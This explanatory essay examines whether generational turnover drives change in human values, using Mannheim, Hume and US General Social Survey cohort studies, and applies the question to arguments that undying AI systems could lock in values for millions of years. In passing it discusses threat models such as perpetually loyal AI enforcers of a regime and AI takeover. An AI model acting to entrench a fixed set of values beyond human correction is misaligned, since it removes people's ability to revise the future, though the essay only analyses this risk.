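# Generational turnover and how long human and AI values last

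## The argument and the terms it uses

Generational turnover is the continual loss of older people through death and the arrival of new people who grow up in different conditions. It happens in every human society and is one way a society's values change. "Values" here means what people care about and aim at, including their moral and political convictions. A population's views on religion or marriage can change because people change their minds, but also because those who held the old view die and their grandchildren never adopt it. In the 1920s, the sociologist Karl Mannheim asked what a society would be like if nobody died. Several writers on the long-term future have recently asked a similar question about artificial intelligence. AI systems need not age and can be copied, so a world in which they held power might keep one set of values for far longer than any human society has, perhaps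 for millions of years.

The strength of that argument depends partly on how much of the change in human values has come from generational turnover, and partly on what would keep changing the values of an AI system that never died.

### What has stopped rulers from fixing their societies in place

Many emperors and dictators have had enormous power over their societies and would have liked to keep things as they were for good, but none managed it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives six reasons why. Powerful people die, and although they can pass power to children or allies, a lot changes in the handover. The rest of the population also changes as one generation replaces another. Governments can only partly monitor and control what goes on under them, which Karnofsky calls chaos. Natural events such as changes in the climate or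 resource shortages upset societies, and other societies can attack. Finally, many governments, elected ones above all, don't want to keep things as they are because they are trying to improve the lives of the people they answer to.

Two of the six reasons, the deaths of rulers and the replacement of the population, are forms of turnover. Karnofsky thinks technology could weaken these two and the next three. His main example is digital people, human-like minds that run as software and need not age or die. If they also multiplied quickly enough to fill a territory to its limit, the population there might hardly change afterwards. Digital people would need few resources, and whoever controlled the server they lived on could monitor everything in their environment. The last reason is the wish to improve things, but Karnofsky expects the rate of improvement to trail off at some point, so some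 government may eventually prefer to stop. In an earlier Cold Takes post, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, he imagined an authoritarian leader who reprograms the citizens' virtual world to undo any change in who holds power.

Of these reasons, he is least willing to dismiss attack from outside. Military competition might end if the first society to develop very advanced AI gained a lead so large that no rival remained, or if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, but he says only that such competition might or might not last. He also calls this one of the less developed parts of his thinking.

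### Drift, lock-in, AGI and weights

Value drift is change over time in what a person, group or AI system aims at, whatever the cause. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on Cardiff University's Open for Debate blog, gives the example of someone who valued a life of action above the life of the mind when young and now puts intellectual pursuits first. Generational turnover is one cause of drift in a society, and another is people changing during their lives, as in this example.

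"Drift" is a neutral term: a society that stops tolerating slavery has drifted as much as one that begins to. Values can drift far over long periods. Brian Tomasik suggests in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* (Reducing Suffering) that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and gender equality. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Old Folks See Culture Change* (Overcoming Bias) that further experience may repair a damaged memory or a false belief, but people whose deep values have changed will not want to change them back. For this reason, he adds, designers of artificial minds have long presumed that such minds would fight hard to keep their values.

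*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest treatment of how values might stop drifting. It defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how the feature would turn out, and much less afterwards. In an interview quoted in *What is lock-in?*, Finnveden said more simply that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Human extinction counts because it settles many questions at once. This section is concerned with global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

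This definition concerns what will probably happen, whereas Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* requires key aspects of a civilisation's future to become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it leaves open who would have to be unable to make the change. A ruler with stable convictions may be able to alter the society but never do it. They admit that their own definition has a drawback, because it covers both a rash decision to freeze someone's current opinions and a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind.

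*AGI and Lock-in* uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI sophisticated enough that people could build a system able to do every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. The argument requires only this human-level ability. Finnveden and his co-authors do not claim that lasting institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, because AI with the right stabilising characteristics could take longer to develop.

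The last term is weights, the stored numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. A computer can copy them exactly, and a copy run on the same program in the same way behaves as the original does. This is the physical basis for saying that an AI system need not die, because its owners can keep copies in many places and reload an old one. Changes to the weights can also cause drift, since a system that keeps learning may do so by changing them.

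### Death as a brake

*AGI and Lock-in* lists ageing and death among the things that have made past states unstable, along with foreign intervention, new technology and rebellion. An authoritarian leader's successor may see things differently, and in democracies views keep changing as new voters replace old ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then observe that neither ageing nor death would have to play any role in future. Medicine might end human ageing, and even if it did not, AGI systems would not age, and copies in many locations would protect them from accidents and assassins.

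The philosopher William MacAskill gives death a larger role. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he calls it "a natural brake on the persistence of any particular set of values", because even entrenched values eventually change as new generations replace the old. AGI could remove this brake. Digital beings do not age, and they can move to new hardware and copy themselves perfectly, so their exact values could persist for potentially millions of years. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that Stalin, in the 1950s, had uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference such a regime could last indefinitely. He adds that biological life extension could have a similar effect.

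The Stalin example is vivid but not, I think one must say, the best case for the conclusion.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had already noted that copies of one person could come into conflict, because people's goals are partly about themselves and each copy would pursue its own happiness. For example, a Politburo of Stalins who each want to be in charge does not seem stable. Finnveden et al. also expect human minds to drift more than they need to, and for both reasons they put more trust in newly designed AI systems.

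MacAskill argues that values could stay the same as one generation replaces another, without anyone living for ever. He thinks most future beings will probably be AI systems, and that their makers will be able to choose what those systems prefer. With enough technology, parents might do the same for their children. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that no regime can make sure its human supporters never waver, but that permanent loyalty would be significantly easier to secure from AI supporters.

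### Three premises

None of these writers sets the matter out quite so baldly, but the argument from turnover comes down to three premises:

1. Generational turnover has caused much of the change in human values.
2. AI systems need not undergo generational turnover.
3. The remaining causes of value drift are weaker than turnover, or someone could suppress them.

If all three premises are true, the values of AI systems, or of the people who gave them those values, could last far longer than the values of any human society. Any one of the premises could be false even if the other two are true.

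The argument claims that generational turnover has driven much of the change in human values. If most change has instead come from living people changing their minds, or from conquest and new technology, a world without death would lose only a minor source of change. Proponents offer little data on how much turnover has contributed. Karnofsky offers only his impression that it "seems like quite a big driver" of change to date, and MacAskill's passage on immortality cites no data. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say it is unclear how large the effect of ageing and death is in practice. They cite one author who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and an analysis in which ending ageing would add only a few years to the average dictator's rule.

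The claim about AI systems could fail because they have turnover too, as companies replace old models with new ones. It could also fail for a more basic reason. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), current AI systems have only preferences acquired through interactions with designers and users, and lack what makes biological values persist outside those interactions. If so, the values of today's systems last only as long as people keep putting them there, and those people eventually die. The proponents, though, are talking about future systems and about institutions that would try hard to make values last.

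Hanson attacked the remaining premise in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He argued that immortality is far from sufficient for stable values. His examples were that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly; that individual people change within a lifetime; and that software never dies, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". The individual is the strongest example, since no death is involved. Firms and nations consist of mortal people, so turnover may be what changes them. Software mostly changes because programmers change it or because the systems around it change.

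The claim that values could last millions of years depends mainly on suppressing causes of change other than turnover. Suppose that values change at a steady rate and that turnover supplies a share *s* of the change. Without turnover, the same amount of change takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long, which is twice as long if turnover supplies half and ten times as long if it supplies nine tenths. If a society's values would ordinarily change beyond recognition in 500 years, stretching that to a million years takes a factor of 2,000. Turnover would then have to account for 99.95 per cent of all change, which nobody claims. This calculation is crude because the causes do not simply add up. If new ideas take hold mainly among the young, a society without young people would resist them too, so other causes would weaken along with turnover.

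### Feasible, likely and good

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly make claims about feasibility. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed specification of values without loss, and to build institutions that pursue those values faithfully until something external stops them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years. They consider the case for preserving information and defending against disruption solid. They are less certain that AI systems could be given the right goals and would keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation.

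Finnveden and his co-authors allow that almost nobody might want to create an institution with a goal that its founders could not later change. Karnofsky likewise grants that a government able to achieve lock-in might not want it. But he also argues, as does *AGI and Lock-in*, that a society must keep avoiding lock-in to stay out of it, but may need to choose it only once. If the chance of entering a permanent state is *p* each year, the chance of still being outside it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a thousand a year, that is about 37 per cent after a thousand years and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand. The argument depends on *p* not shrinking towards zero. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that if permanent states had become permanently very unlikely, the world would already have stabilised to some degree.

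Unlike the others, MacAskill makes a claim about likelihood. He thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects, and he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. These predictions depend on AGI arriving and on powerful people trying to keep their power, as they often have. He says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur.

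Lasting values would not necessarily be good ones. Karnofsky calls lock-in a scary possibility by default, though he can imagine good kinds, such as permanent protection of human rights. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow that lock-in could be good, and add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent. Writers usually illustrate the danger by looking to the past. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if people had trained AI systems in the 1960s, those systems would have had worse moral defects than today's, and many people at the time would have seen no problem.

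A similar worry arises about human life extension. According to The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research*, the one serious ethical objection to extreme life extension is that very long lives would slow generational turnover and so might impede moral advancement. This objection assumes that turnover has, on the whole, changed values for the better.

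## What the replacement of generations does to a society's values

Mannheim (1952), in *The Problem of Generations*, the English version of a 1928 essay, asked readers to imagine a society in which one generation lived forever and no other followed it. By comparing this society with ordinary ones, he identified five features of social life that exist only because people are born and die. New participants in the culture keep arriving, old ones keep leaving, and the members of any one generation live through only a limited stretch of history. People must therefore keep handing on what they have accumulated. Finally, one generation passes into the next continuously and not in jumps. Mannheim deliberately left out physical and mental ageing, so the people in his imagined society do not decline.

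### Fresh contact and forgetting

Mannheim's main claim about newcomers is that they make "fresh contact" with existing customs and ideas. Because they come from outside, they relate to these differently from the people who made them, and will take them up and develop them differently. People can also make fresh contact later in life, as when a peasant moves to a town, a person emigrates, an adolescent leaves home or someone rises in social class. All of them change visibly in outlook as well as in knowledge, but unlike newborns they bring an earlier life with them. Mannheim therefore thought the arrival of new people was potentially a much more radical source of change than any shift in the circumstances of people already alive.

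Only the milder kind of fresh contact would remain in the society of immortals. Mannheim predicted that a fundamental attitude or intellectual trend, once established there, would probably last forever. He saw some advantage in this but also a danger of one-sidedness. The immortals could escape that danger only if they could experience and know everything and had enough "elasticity of mind" to start afresh at any time. Real people have no such minds, and he thought the steady arrival of new people makes up for the lack. Some accumulated culture is lost in the process, but newcomers can also reassess the culture they inherit, drop what is no longer useful and want things their parents did not.

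The prediction therefore depends on how much adult minds can change. Mannheim's evidence on that point is thin. He cites the linguist Antoine Meillet for the claim that a person's spoken dialect does not change after 25, and he observes that adults who move to a new country consciously change some of their ways but never adapt as thoroughly as children do. Accent may well be a special case, since people who have kept the same accent since school have changed their religion or their politics.

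Mannheim argues that deaths allow a society to forget, and that a human race that lived for ever "would have to learn to forget". He thinks that only memories people acquire for themselves in real situations, not those they take over from others, really stick and have binding power. As people grow older, they build up a framework of such experience that largely determines in advance where each new event fits. The young have less of this "ballast", which makes it easier for them to live in a changing world.

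Mannheim gives special weight to first impressions. Early experiences form a first layer, which a person takes to be the natural view of the world, and later experiences get their meaning from it, whether they seem to confirm or contradict it. Even someone who spends a lifetime rejecting what he learned as a child is still oriented by it. Successive generations therefore tend to fight different opponents. The old may still be struggling against something that doesn't exist for the young, and Mannheim thinks this is much of the reason history doesn't move in a straight line. Among immortals, everyone would still have the old opponents in mind, and the first layer would consist of mankind's earliest experiences.

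### How newcomers come to resemble their elders

A way of life can outlast its founders because people pass it on to newcomers. Mannheim's immortals would not need to transmit their culture, but mortal people do so constantly and mostly without noticing. Children absorb attitudes that still work in daily life, and neither they nor their teachers are aware of it. Deliberate teaching covers less, mainly matters that have at some point become problematic. Mannheim thought real questioning begins at about 17, when the attitudes absorbed unnoticed are already in place. He says radical youth movements change only the part of consciousness open to reflection, and never realise that the rest is unchanged. Transmission is imperfect, and small losses may add up over many generations, but much survives from one generation to the next.

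Because generations overlap, some of the change in older people's minds is an indirect result of births. The oldest people in a society are seldom the first to deal with the youngest, because intermediate age groups are closer to both. Young people also influence their elders, as pupils do when they educate their teachers. Mannheim thought that the old become more receptive to the young as social change speeds up, and that in some matters they may adapt better than the middle-aged, who have not yet been able to let go of their original approach.

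The philosopher David Hume argues in *Of the Original Contract* that if one generation died all at once and another took its place, "as is the case with silk-worms and butterflies", the new one could choose its own form of government without regard to its ancestors' laws. He adds that it would need enough sense to choose, which he says men never have. But because people are born and die every hour, he thinks a stable government requires each new generation to conform to the established constitution and nearly follow the path its fathers marked out. He accepts that some innovation is unavoidable, but says no individual has a right to make violent innovations.

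Hume was writing about allegiance to governments, and partly about how people ought to behave. His observations on conquest are more purely descriptive, and they count against the idea that new people bring new values. He says that subjects of a new regime obey at first from fear, but over time they come to regard a family they once considered usurpers as their lawful princes. Once people learn that their ancestors have lived for ages under the same family, they acquiesce at once. Together with Mannheim's point about first impressions, this suggests that replacement can entrench a change as well as undo one, because the people who remember the old order die and their successors have known only the new one.

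### When a new generation changes anything

Mannheim rejected the assumption that the young are progressive and the old conservative. In the Germany of his time, old liberals were often more progressive than some sections of the young, such as the members of the student associations. He thought that whether young people become conservative, reactionary or progressive depends mainly on whether the existing society gives them openings to pursue their own ends. Young people can re-orient whatever movement they join, so young conservatives and young socialists each adapt their own tradition to present conditions.

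People of the same age may also respond to the same events in opposite ways. Mannheim describes two groups among the young Germans of the early nineteenth century, one romantic and increasingly conservative, the other rationalist and liberal. He considers both part of one generation because they were arguing over the same problems. Averaging the views of everyone born around 1790 would hide this split. New ideas also do not always start with the young. Mannheim notes that isolated older people very often develop an attitude that a later generation then makes common, and he gives Nietzsche as a forerunner of the neo-romantics of the 1920s.

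Mannheim saw that in communities that change very slowly, such as the peasantry, one generation followed another without any visible break. Generations replaced one another by the same biological process in the cities, so that process could not explain why the cities changed faster. He used this reasoning against earlier writers who had tried to derive the rhythm of history from the length of a generation. The French philosopher Auguste Comte, for instance, had argued that longer lives would slow progress and shorter ones speed it up, because the old would restrain society for a longer or shorter time. Mannheim replied that generations succeed one another at a constant speed, which cannot explain a change of pace.

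That reply is sound, but it doesn't answer the hypothetical questions that Comte and Mannheim asked. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and another didn't, since it surrounds both, but neither could burn without it. An undying society would lack generational turnover, as if the oxygen were gone. Turnover also varies somewhat between countries, since Mannheim reports an estimate by the statistician Gustav Rümelin that a generation lasted about 36 years in Germany and 34 in France.

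### Cohorts

Demographers measure generational turnover in cohorts because "generation" is a loose term. A cohort is all the people born in the same year or span of years. Norman Ryder made it a central term in the study of social change with an essay first published in 1965, *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder, 1985). The essay describes how society persists although its members die, through what Ryder calls "demographic metabolism", and in particular through the yearly arrival of a new birth cohort. New cohorts may threaten stability, but they also give a society the opportunity to transform itself. The idea extends to any group that people enter and leave. The encyclopedia article *Cohort Change* mentions new graduate students and new employees. A firm can go through several cohorts of employees in the time it takes a nation to replace one birth cohort.

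Ryder was right to call the replacement of generations an "opportunity" for change, because even rapid replacement can leave a society's values as they were. How much it changes them depends on how different the newcomers are from the people they replace.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose that researchers know what percentage of each cohort supports some view. The average for the whole population is each cohort's share of the population multiplied by its own average, added up over all the cohorts:

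*M* = *s*₁*m*₁ + *s*₂*m*₂ + *s*₃*m*₃ + …

A society's average, *M*, is the sum of each cohort's average, *m*, weighted by the cohort's share of the population, *s*. *M* can change only if the shares or the cohort averages change. Cohort replacement is the part of the change that comes from shifting shares, as old cohorts die out and new ones appear. Within-cohort change is the part that comes from changes in *m* among people born at the same time.

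If both happen at once, a cohort contributes two amounts to the change in *M*. One is the change in its share times the average of its earlier and later values of *m*. The other is the change in its *m* times the average of its earlier and later shares. These add up exactly to the change in *s* × *m*. A cohort present at only one of the two dates has only one value of *m*, so its whole contribution counts as replacement.

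If a population has three equal cohorts, and 20 per cent of the oldest, 40 per cent of the middle one and 60 per cent of the youngest support a view, average support is 40 per cent. If the oldest cohort then dies and a new one of the same size comes of age with 80 per cent support, the average rises to (40 + 60 + 80) / 3 = 60 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

If support in the two surviving cohorts also rises by five points, to 45 and 65 per cent, the average becomes (45 + 65 + 80) / 3, or 63.3 per cent. Replacement adds 20 points, because the newcomers add 80/3 and the loss of the oldest cohort takes away 20/3. The other 3.3 points come from the survivors, who are two thirds of the population and whose support rose by five points. Replacement therefore accounts for about 86 per cent of the rise.

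In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh (1992) pointed out that writers tend to assume public opinion changes because people change their minds, when it may also change because new generations replace older ones. Firebaugh adapted existing methods for breaking a difference into its components so that repeated surveys could separate the two causes, and found that both had contributed substantially to the decline of traditional views on gender roles in the United States.

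The split is an accounting method, and it can mislead about causes in at least two ways. If parents change their views because of what their children think, as Mannheim supposed they might, the formula counts this as within-cohort change, even though the children caused it. A cohort's average can also move without anyone changing their mind. If 40 out of 100 people born in the same year support a view, and 20 opponents but no supporters die, support in that cohort rises to 50 per cent.

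The share that comes from replacement also isn't a direct measure of how slowly a society without births or deaths would change. In the example, people changing their minds accounted for 14 per cent of the rise, or 3.3 points. Without births or deaths, the oldest cohort would still be there, and if support among its members also rose by five points, the average would rise by five points. The same total rise would then take about 4.7 times as long, not seven times as the 14 per cent share might suggest.

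### Arrivals and deaths

Generational turnover consists of births and deaths, and a society could in principle lose one and keep the other. In this example, three cohorts of equal size start with 20, 40 and 60 per cent support, nobody changes their mind, and every new cohort is the same size and arrives with 80 per cent support. With births but no deaths, average support after one step is (20 + 40 + 60 + 80) / 4, or 50 per cent. With deaths but no births, it is (40 + 60) / 2, also 50 per cent. With neither, it stays at 40 per cent for ever. The table follows these three societies, and one with both births and deaths, over more steps. Each step is the time in which one new cohort comes of age, one old cohort dies out, or both.

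| Steps | Births and deaths | Births only | Deaths only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 56 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | nobody left | 40 |
| 9 | 80 | 70 | nobody left | 40 |

Deaths alone can shift the average only within the range of views that people already hold. The average rises to 60, the level of the youngest cohort at the start, and then nobody is left. The society needs newcomers to get beyond 60. With both births and deaths, the average reaches 80 in three steps. With births alone, it rises more slowly, taking nine steps to reach 70 and never quite reaching 80, because the original three cohorts remain.

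If every cohort were the same size, a society's average values would change half as fast over the long run without deaths. Suppose each new cohort differs from the one before by two points on some scale of values, always in the same direction. With births and deaths, the average moves two points with each new cohort. With births only, it moves one point, because it is then the average of everybody who has ever lived, which lies midway between the first cohort and the latest. If the population instead doubled with every new cohort, the newcomers would always be half of everybody, and the average would soon move nearly two points each time, even without deaths.

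In the simple model, ending death while births continued at the old rate would remove only half of the drift, which bears on MacAskill's description of death as a natural brake. All of the drift would disappear if births stopped as well. Karnofsky's digital people would have neither deaths nor new arrivals once they had filled their territory, and the halt in arrivals would contribute more to ending the drift than the absence of death.

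The model probably understates the importance of deaths, though, because it assumes that newcomers' views don't depend on those of the existing population. Hume and Mannheim both expected the young to take much of their outlook from the people already there. If each new cohort ends up halfway between the existing average and the 80 per cent it would otherwise have reached, the first arrives at 60 per cent. The average then rises from 40 to 53.3 per cent with births and deaths, but only to 45 per cent with births alone. Deaths now multiply the first step by about 2.7, instead of doubling it. Without deaths, each new generation of children would also have more elders to learn from than the last. And the average counts everyone equally, although the old often hold more than their share of offices and property.

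### When replacement stops moving the average

In the society with births and deaths, average support stops changing after the third step. People are still born and die at the same rate, but those who die and those who replace them all belong to cohorts with 80 per cent support. Replacement moves the average only while new cohorts differ from the ones they replace. Replacement alone can therefore drive a long trend only if newcomers keep differing from their predecessors, or if there are still older people whose views formed under different conditions, which lasts no longer than a lifetime.

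The effect of replacement can also be large when the society as a whole is not changing. If 60 per cent of every cohort support a view when young, 40 per cent in middle age and 20 per cent in old age, support in the three living cohorts is 20, 40 and 60 per cent, as before. One step later the oldest cohort has died, support in the other two has fallen by 20 points each, and a new cohort has arrived at 60, so the average is still 40. In the formula, replacement raises the average by 13.3 points and within-cohort change lowers it by 13.3, and the same happens at every later step.

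If births and deaths then stopped in that society, everyone would keep getting older, and average support would fall from 40 to 20 per cent and stay there. The average would not fall if support declines with age because of bodily ageing and these people, like Mannheim's immortals, did not age physically.

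## How much value change in surveys comes from replacement

Most of the measurements come from the General Social Survey (GSS). Since 1972, its interviewers have asked American adults many of the same questions, every year at first and later every second year. Each round uses a new sample, so researchers can usually follow a cohort through the decades but not a person.

Firebaugh used GSS answers from 1972 to 1988 to study gender roles. Replacement moved the average steadily away from traditional views, while the effect of people changing their minds was erratic from one survey to the next.

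### Climate and weather

James Davis, the founder of the GSS, called the slow change between cohorts "climate" and the change within cohorts "weather". His *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau* followed 42 GSS questions from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. The overall trend was more liberal than conservative. Each new cohort was more liberal than the last, but for part of that period the people already in the population were becoming more conservative.

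Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, extended the analysis to every suitable question that interviewers had asked at least four times over at least twenty years. These gave 283 variables on opinions, behaviour and identity, covering 1972 to 2018. For each variable, he measured how much birth cohort improved the prediction of a person's answer after accounting for survey year, and how much survey year improved it after accounting for cohort. He merged the 118 birth years into 32 groups to match the 32 surveys, because having more categories would have favoured cohort. Cohort improved the prediction more than survey year did for 195 variables (69 per cent), including 23 of the 25 that changed most.

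The table gives some of his results. The figures are correlations, so 0 means that the factor adds nothing to the prediction.

| GSS question | Added by birth cohort | Added by survey year |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties for an atheist | .31 | .04 |
| Whether premarital sex is wrong | .29 | .07 |
| Whether men should be the breadwinners | .29 | .09 |
| Approval of gay marriage | .23 | .23 |
| Whether same-sex sex is wrong | .20 | .15 |
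| Legalising marijuana | .18 | .19 |
| Defence spending | .14 | .20 |
| Confidence in banks | .13 | .22 |
| Confidence in the press | .04 | .22 |

Views on sex, gender and free speech changed mainly through generational replacement. In the early 1970s, 62 per cent of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex was always wrong, while 51 per cent of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Neither group's views changed much afterwards. Confidence in institutions and views on military spending shifted mainly because people of all ages changed their answers together. The share of Americans who thought the military budget was too low rose from 11 per cent as the Vietnam War wound down to 60 per cent in 1980, too large a change for replacement to have caused in a few years.

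I hesitate to call all of these "values" in the same sense. Someone who loses confidence in banks after a financial crisis may have the same values as before and a lower opinion of bankers. The questions in the table closest to moral conviction are mostly ones where the change came mainly from replacement, with attitudes to gay people the major exception. This strengthens the argument that death and birth matter.

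Newer cohorts have also stopped adding to several of the trends driven by replacement. Each cohort up to those born in 1966 rejected the male breadwinner more firmly than the one before, but the cohorts born over the next thirty years held very similar views. On premarital sex, later cohorts adopted the baby boomers' position. In such cases the average could still rise for a while as the oldest people died. Other views hardly moved even though most of the adult population had been replaced. Only people aged 64 or over in 2018 had been adults in 1972, yet abortion ranked 237th of the 283 variables for total change and gun regulation 251st.

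The direction of change was mostly the same between and within cohorts. On opinions and attitudes, the most recent cohorts were more liberal than the earliest on 62 per cent of questions and more conservative on 5 per cent. Within cohorts, opinion became more liberal on 51 per cent and more conservative on 11 per cent. The conservative shift that Davis described had ended by the 1990s.

*Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than its title suggests. It examined 10,830 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999. Of the variation in the texts that time could explain, 54.7 per cent was better explained by the author's year of birth than by the year of publication. Writers changed during their careers, but much more slowly as they aged. Literary practice is not morality, but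 the study covers 120 years, compared with about 50 for the GSS, and does not depend on what people tell an interviewer.

### The exception: same-sex relationships

American opinion on same-sex relationships has changed about as far and as fast as any moral opinion on record. The share of adults who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, divided this rise into change within cohorts and change from cohort replacement, both for the whole period and for three shorter ones. Their method fits a straight line to survey year and another to birth year. They multiply the slope for survey year by the length of the period to get the within-cohort part, and the slope for birth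 year by the shift in the population's average birth year to get the replacement part. The last two columns below are their estimates divided by the number of years.

| Period | Total change (points) | Within cohorts | Replacement | Within cohorts, per year | Replacement, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 | −0.26 | 0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
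| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

Replacement and within-cohort change do not add up exactly to the total because opinion did not move in straight lines, and the gap is quite large in the first period. Over the whole period, people changing their minds accounted for 58 per cent of the rise and replacement for 37 per cent. Replacement was always positive and never exceeded about half a point a year, while within-cohort change went from slightly negative to more than a point a year. Firebaugh had found the same contrast in views on gender, with steady replacement and erratic individual change.

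Kranjac and Wagmiller connect the acceleration with a shift in public debate from religion to civil rights, more openly gay people in public and private life, and the legalisation of same-sex marriage, beginning in Massachusetts. They do not claim to have shown that any of these caused it.

They also held constant the population's ethnic make-up, education, region, family structure, political views and church attendance. This cut the replacement effect by 46 per cent over the whole period and by 60 to 70 per cent within the shorter ones. I don't think this shows that replacement mattered less, because political views and churchgoing themselves differ between generations, so holding them constant removes part of the effect of replacement. But it does show that newcomers differ from the people who have died in more than their year of birth. Hout likewise found that the liberal trend in racial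 attitudes shrank noticeably when he allowed for ethnicity, education and immigration, and he suggests that the growth of the Hispanic and Asian populations had reduced prejudice.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier table, where birth cohort added slightly more than survey year on the same question, but the two studies measure different things. Hout measures how well each factor predicts individual answers. When young people replace old ones while everybody is also becoming more tolerant, birth year and survey year carry much of the same information. Together they explain about 14 per cent of the variation in answers, but the parts unique to each factor add up to only about 6 per cent, and his measure assigns the rest to neither. Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures are the better guide to how far the average would have moved without replacement.

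On those figures, a population with no births or deaths after 1973 would have moved about 27 points instead of 47, and would have needed about 1.7 times as long to move the full 47. This assumes older people would have changed just as much without young people around to influence them, which is doubtful.

### Age, period and cohort

All of these studies have a problem that a larger sample can't fix. A person's answer may depend on their age, on what is happening at the time of the survey (a period effect) and on the conditions in which their cohort grew up, but the survey year and birth year together determine age. As Vaisey (2023) puts it in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, there are three effects to estimate and only two real variables to estimate them with.

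Suppose that each year of age changes support for some view by *a* points, each calendar year by *p* points, and each later year of birth by *c* points. Then

support = *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year + a constant.

Since age is year minus birth year, this is the same as

support = (*a* + *p*) × year + (*c* − *a*) × birth year + a constant.

Surveys can measure the two sums in brackets but not *a*, *p* and *c* individually, because any value of *a* will fit the data if *p* and *c* shift to match. The "within-cohort" part of a decomposition therefore mixes the effects of ageing and of the times, and the "replacement" part mixes the effects of cohort and ageing, as Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge.

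In their first period, 1973 to 1991, acceptance of same-sex relationships fell by 0.26 points per calendar year within cohorts and was 0.28 points higher for each later year of birth. Two readings fit these figures equally well. In the first, ageing had no effect (*a* = 0), public opinion was turning against gay people (*p* = −0.26), and each cohort was more tolerant than the last (*c* = 0.28). In the second, people lost 0.26 points of tolerance with each year of age (*a* = −0.26), there was no period effect (*p* = 0), and cohorts hardly differed (*c* = 0.02). Replacement was slowly making the country more tolerant under the first reading, despite the hostile public mood, whereas under the second people were only getting older.

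Later data favour the first reading. After 1991 the same cohorts became more accepting as they aged, by 0.87 points a year. If ageing does make people less accepting, there must also have been a period effect of 1.13 points a year in the opposite direction. That is possible, but it would need supporting evidence.

Hout leaves age out of his main model and tests for age effects indirectly, by checking whether cohorts changed differently over the same years. He found significant differences for only 25 of his 283 variables, including retirement and marriage, which obviously depend on age. This check detects age effects that are concentrated in part of life, but it would miss a steady effect, in which each added year matters as much at 30 as at 70, because the cohort and period slopes would absorb it.

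Forecasts for a population that doesn't die depend a good deal on whether value change within cohorts comes from the times or from ageing. If it comes from the times, its direction will depend on future events. If it comes from ageing, it will depend on whether people who live for centuries keep ageing in the ways that change values.

### Do adults change their minds?

Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so they show whether individuals who change their answers keep the new ones. They do not separate the effects of age from those of period, since someone interviewed two years later is also two years older.

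Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compare two models in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. In the active-updating model, a person's answer is their previous answer plus the effect of whatever has influenced them since, so each change becomes the starting point for the next answer. In the settled-dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and each answer is that baseline plus a temporary influence or error that is gone by the next interview. If the second model is right, replacement is nearly the only way a population can change permanently.

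Three interviews with the same people are enough to test whether they update their views or have settled dispositions. If people update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because it also reflects what happened between the first two interviews. If dispositions are settled, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 GSS questions, using three panels between 2006 and 2014, each interviewed three times over four years.

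For 75 questions, about 40 per cent, Kiley and Vaisey found no sign that people were updating their views. For most of the rest, the second answer predicted the third only slightly better than the first answer did. One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 switched between the first interview and the second. If none of them had really changed, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview by chance. The actual number was 147, so Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, had changed for good. By the same method, they found lasting change in under 1 per cent of people on most questions, and in no more than 5 per cent on any question.

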